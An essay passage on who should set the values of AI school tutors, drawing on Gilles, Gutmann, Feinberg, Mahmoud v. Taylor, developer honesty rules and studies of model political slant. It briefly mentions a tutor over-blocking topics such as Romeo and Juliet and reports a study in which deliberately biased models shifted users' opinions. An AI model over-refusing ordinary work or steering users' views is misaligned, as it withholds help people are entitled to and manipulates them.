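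Magisterium AI, from the company Longbeard, illustrates how a Catholic assistant might answer pupils directly. It isn't a school tutor, but anyone can ask it about Catholic doctrine, and it retrieves and cites passages from Church documents. If a pupil asked when human life begins, a tutor that worked this way could cite paragraph 2270 of the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, which requires absolute respect for human life from the moment of conception. The tutor could also attribute that answer to the Church. Retrieval suits doctrine better than algebra because the Church sets out its teaching in an authoritative text with numbered paragraphs.

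The pupil may then ask why other people disagree. Church documents describe opposing arguments mainly to reject them, so the school has to decide whether the tutor may go beyond the documents it retrieves and use its general knowledge to present the other side as its defenders would.

### Parents first: Gilles

The law professor Stephen Gilles (1996), in *On Educating Children: A Parentalist Manifesto*, argues that the state should defer to parents' choices about their children's education unless those choices are plainly unreasonable. He gives two main reasons. First, parents usually know their own child better than officials do and care more about how the child turns out. Second, people disagree reasonably about how to live, so the state has no neutral view of the good life to teach, and overriding parents means replacing one contested view with another.

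Applied to tutors, this would give a family a strong claim to a tutor that teaches the family's view of marriage, or at least to one that avoids the subject. It would also make a single national tutor look suspicious, even if it taught maths well.

James Dwyer, another legal scholar, argued against the very idea of parents' rights. We don't normally think people have a right to direct someone else's life according to their own religion, and Dwyer sees no reason to make an exception for children. Even a loving parent can be badly wrong, and the child suffers the consequences.

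A parentalist can answer that somebody has to decide for a six-year-old, and that officials make mistakes too. A parent's mistake harms the children in one family, while a ministry's mistake in a system prompt reaches every pupil in the country at once. I think this argument is stronger for AI tutors than it was for schools, where thousands of teachers softened the ministry's decisions. But it supports having many tutors more than it supports giving parents the final say over any one of them.

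### Citizens together: Gutmann

In *Democratic Education*, the political philosopher Amy Gutmann (1987) argues that parents, citizens and professional teachers should share control of schooling, with democratic bodies settling much of what they disagree about. In her view, a majority may make choices that a philosopher would think mistaken, because a society should be able to decide together what to pass on to its children.

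She puts two limits on the majority. Nonrepression forbids the state, or any group within it, to use education to stifle rational deliberation about different ways of living and of organising society. Nondiscrimination forbids the state to leave any educable child without a proper education. So a school board could tell a tutor to spend more time on national history, but not to hide the opposition's arguments.

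Religious critics reply that "rational deliberation" is less neutral than it sounds, since some faiths value obedience above questioning. The political theorist William Galston made a version of this point, arguing that a liberal state needs tolerant, law-abiding citizens but doesn't need children to doubt what their parents taught them. Gutmann answered that schools that teach students to weigh a politician's claims will also teach them, to some extent, to weigh a preacher's, even if the schools don't intend to, because the same skill applies to both.

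Gutmann's theory presumes that citizens can see and argue about what their schools teach, so it doesn't simply leave the decision to whichever government is in office. If Enríquez is right that Salvadorans hear little about how the programme works, then under this theory the government has less authority over Grok's instructions than an election result would suggest.

### The adult the child will become: Feinberg

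Joel Feinberg's *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) describes rights that children can't exercise until they are adults, such as the right to choose a religion or a career. Other people can violate these "rights-in-trust" in advance by removing the choice before the child grows up. Feinberg discusses *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade. He argues that an education that prepares a child only for Amish farming closes off every other life before the child has had a say.

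The philosopher Claudia Mills has criticised the idea, pointing out that nobody can keep all of a child's options open and that trying to may produce a child who has sampled everything without committing to anything. A deep religious life may be an option that is hard to take up at 25 without having grown up in it.

A weaker version of the claim is still defensible. Parents don't owe a child every possible future, but they shouldn't deliberately remove the main ones, and a child loses more of them through ignorance than through belief. A girl who learns at school that God made the world in six days, and also learns what biologists think and why, can still become a biologist or a nun. Under this version, a tutor may teach a faith as true, as long as it doesn't keep the pupil from finding out what others believe.

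### *Mahmoud v. Taylor* and a tutor without a script

Parents in the United States can make a version of Gilles's claim in court. *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, which the Supreme Court decided on 27 June 2025, concerned picture books with gay and transgender characters that the schools of Montgomery County, Maryland, had added to lessons from kindergarten to fifth grade. The school board at first let parents withdraw their children from these lessons, then stopped. Muslim, Catholic and Orthodox parents sued.

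The Court ruled 6–3 for the parents. Justice Alito's majority opinion held that the lessons burdened the parents' religious exercise because they presented certain views on sex and marriage as things to celebrate and pressured young children to agree. The board's guidance to teachers on answering children's objections also counted against it. While the case continued, the board had to tell these parents in advance whenever it planned to use one of the books or a similar one, and excuse their children. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor warned that parents could object to a vast range of ordinary lessons and that schools couldn't manage the notices.

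The ruling is about books, which a parent can read beforehand. A tutor's words don't exist until a pupil types something. Suppose that one conversation in 500 touches on a subject to which a family objects, and that a child has 300 conversations in a school year. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one such exchange is

1 − (1 − 0.002)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

These numbers are invented, but even a very low rate adds up, and the school can't say in September which Tuesday it will be.

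The school could let the family opt out of the tutor, but the child would also lose its help with fractions. It could instead add the family's excluded subjects to the system prompt for that child and have the tutor refer those questions to a teacher or parent. That seems better to me, but it requires the school to keep a record of what each family believes, and a tutor that blocks too broadly will refuse to discuss *Romeo and Juliet*. Sending parents the transcript afterwards would help them talk to their child, but it wouldn't give them advance notice.

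The majority in *Mahmoud* said that such cases depend on the facts, including the children's age and whether the school presents the material neutrally. This favours a tutor that describes a disagreement more than one instructed to affirm a side. A court might treat a pupil's own question differently from a lesson a teacher planned, but the ruling doesn't settle that point. It also doesn't bind private schools or anyone outside the United States.

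### What the public wants from AI in schools

Opinion polls provide little information about values, because their questions are mostly about uses of AI. In the 2025 PDK Poll, an annual survey of American adults on public schools, about six in ten supported AI tutoring, but fewer than four in ten supported students' use of AI for homework. Support for both had dropped since 2024. Nearly seven in ten opposed giving AI software access to students' grades and personal information.

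Many of the respondents had no children at school, but the difference between their answers on tutoring and on homework suggests that the public has noticed the gap in method and wants somebody to close it. The answer on personal data is awkward for my solution to the *Mahmoud* problem, because a family's religion is highly personal data.

### What developers let a deployer say

Whoever wins the argument about authority can direct the model only within the limits set by its developer's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have published theirs. The table compares the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec with the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026.

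| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Contested questions, by default | Describe the significant views fairly, with more room for the better supported | Give balanced information and don't volunteer opinions on hot-button issues |
| Settled facts | Avoid false balance | State them plainly, even when unwelcome |
| One-sided material | Allowed on request; deployers generally shouldn't set the model to shift users' views unprompted | Allowed where the context makes clear that the model is arguing a side |
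| False statements | Ruled out by default, though explicit instructions can override this, as in role-play | Almost never allowed as sincere assertions, whatever the deployer wants |

On balance, the two companies want nearly the same thing, but they differ most in the last row. OpenAI treats honesty towards the user as a default that a deployer can change, at least for purposes such as giving the model a persona. Anthropic comes close to an absolute rule against lying, and says a deployer can't order the model to give users false information that could deceive them.

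One clarification of Anthropic's rule matters to religious schools. Claude may answer within a framework when the context makes the framework clear. Anthropic gives the example of explaining what a religious teaching means to those who believe it. This isn't lying, because nobody takes the explanation for Claude's own view.

Published rules describe what a developer is aiming for, and models sometimes miss. A school should test the tutor it actually has.

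### One lesson on evolution, four deployers

In a biology lesson on human origins, a fifteen-year-old might ask the tutor, "Did we really come from the same ancestor as chimps?" Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans have 24 pairs of chromosomes, and humans have 23. If all of them descend from a common ancestor with 24 pairs, two of the ancestor's chromosomes must have joined in the human line. The middle of the joined chromosome should then contain the kind of DNA normally found at a chromosome's tips. The chromosome should also have the remains of a second centromere, the pinched part of which each chromosome normally has one, and human chromosome 2 has both features.

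A state school wants the tutor to teach the standard account well. The tutor might explain the chromosome count and ask what the pupil would expect to find in the middle of a chromosome if it had formed from two joined together. If the pupil adds that their church teaches otherwise, the tutor can acknowledge this without mocking the belief or presenting it as a rival finding in biology. Both developers' defaults already favour this approach. Gutmann opposed teaching creationism as science in public schools because it would substitute one group's religion for standards of evidence that citizens can share.

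**A religious school that presents doctrine as doctrine** writes in its system prompt that God created human beings directly, that the tutor should teach this as the school's belief, and that pupils also need the biology for their exam. The reply could open with what the school believes and the passage in Genesis that it relies on, then explain what biologists conclude and go through the evidence from chromosome 2. Everything in it is true, including the statement about what the school believes. Both companies' rules allow it. So would the weaker version of Feinberg's claim, because the pupil leaves the lesson knowing both accounts and which is which. (A Catholic school would have less need of such a prompt, as the Church accepts that the human body may have evolved.)

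A school might tell the tutor to say that geneticists have found nothing to connect humans with other apes. That is a false statement about what scientists have found, even if the school calls it religious. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to make it but still be willing to teach the school's doctrine as doctrine. OpenAI's text is less clear. The company discourages deployers from steering users' views, but some explicit instructions override its honesty rule, and I'm not confident how a given model would respond.

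A school could avoid the fight by telling the tutor not to discuss human origins, since developers let deployers restrict a tutor's subjects. Anthropic requires Claude to tell users what it can't help with, so the pupil would at least learn that there is something to look up elsewhere. But leaving a subject out can keep a pupil as ignorant as a lie would, and neither company's rules do much to prevent that, so an exam board or an inspector would have to.

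A parent at home has the least control. OpenAI's parental controls have no setting for what ChatGPT teaches about origins, so a parent has to sit down with the child and ask for an explanation based on the family's beliefs. Either company's model can give one, since the premise is explicit. The case is less clear if the parent asks for a lesson that states the family's belief as a scientific finding and then gives it to the child, who doesn't know what the parent asked for. A rule that lets "the user" agree to a falsehood works badly when one person makes the request and another reads the result.

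When the child later asks the same question alone in a new chat, the model will most likely give the standard answer. A school can therefore shape what a child hears from a model more than the child's parents can. Gilles would say parents should have the greater influence, though Feinberg might be relieved that they don't.

### Measuring slant

All of this assumes that a model's default is balanced. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that gives a model the same task from opposite political sides, such as defending each party's health policy, and checks whether the two replies are equally thorough and willing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic devised the test and used its own model, Claude, as the main grader. The gaps between the top three are also too small to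 mean much.

Grok's score is the surprising one, given its record. But an average over hundreds of prepared questions can't rule out a terrible answer to a single question, or terrible answers after someone edits the prompt. For a ministry, that risk is probably more important than the average.

Readers may see slant that such a test doesn't pick up. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge replies from 24 models to political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw most of the models as leaning left. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, the replies seemed less slanted. That is encouraging for deployers, because a sentence or two in a system prompt can help.

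A model's political slant matters more if it influences the people who use it. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) had people talk to models that the researchers had deliberately biased to the left or the right. Participants' opinions and choices moved towards the model's side, even when it wasn't their own.

Every participant in these two studies was an adult, the topic was American politics, and the models are now old. None of the three tests involved a tutor. A biology tutor that mentions a contested subject twice a term is a much weaker influence than a chatbot that spends a whole session arguing about taxes, and a pupil also has parents, friends and a teacher. But an adult arguing about taxes usually has an opinion already, and a twelve-year-old may not. I can't tell from this evidence whether a tutor would sway pupils more or less than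 these chatbots swayed adults.

El Salvador could test how Grok affects students' thinking on contested subjects. It plans to bring its programme to every public school within 18 months and can't reach them all at once, so it could choose at random which schools go first. It could then ask students in both groups what they believe about a few contested subjects and, more usefully, ask them to state the case for the side they reject. If the tutor left students' opinions unchanged but made them worse at stating the opposing case, that would be the kind of harm Gutmann and Feinberg worry about, and a survey of opinions alone would miss it.
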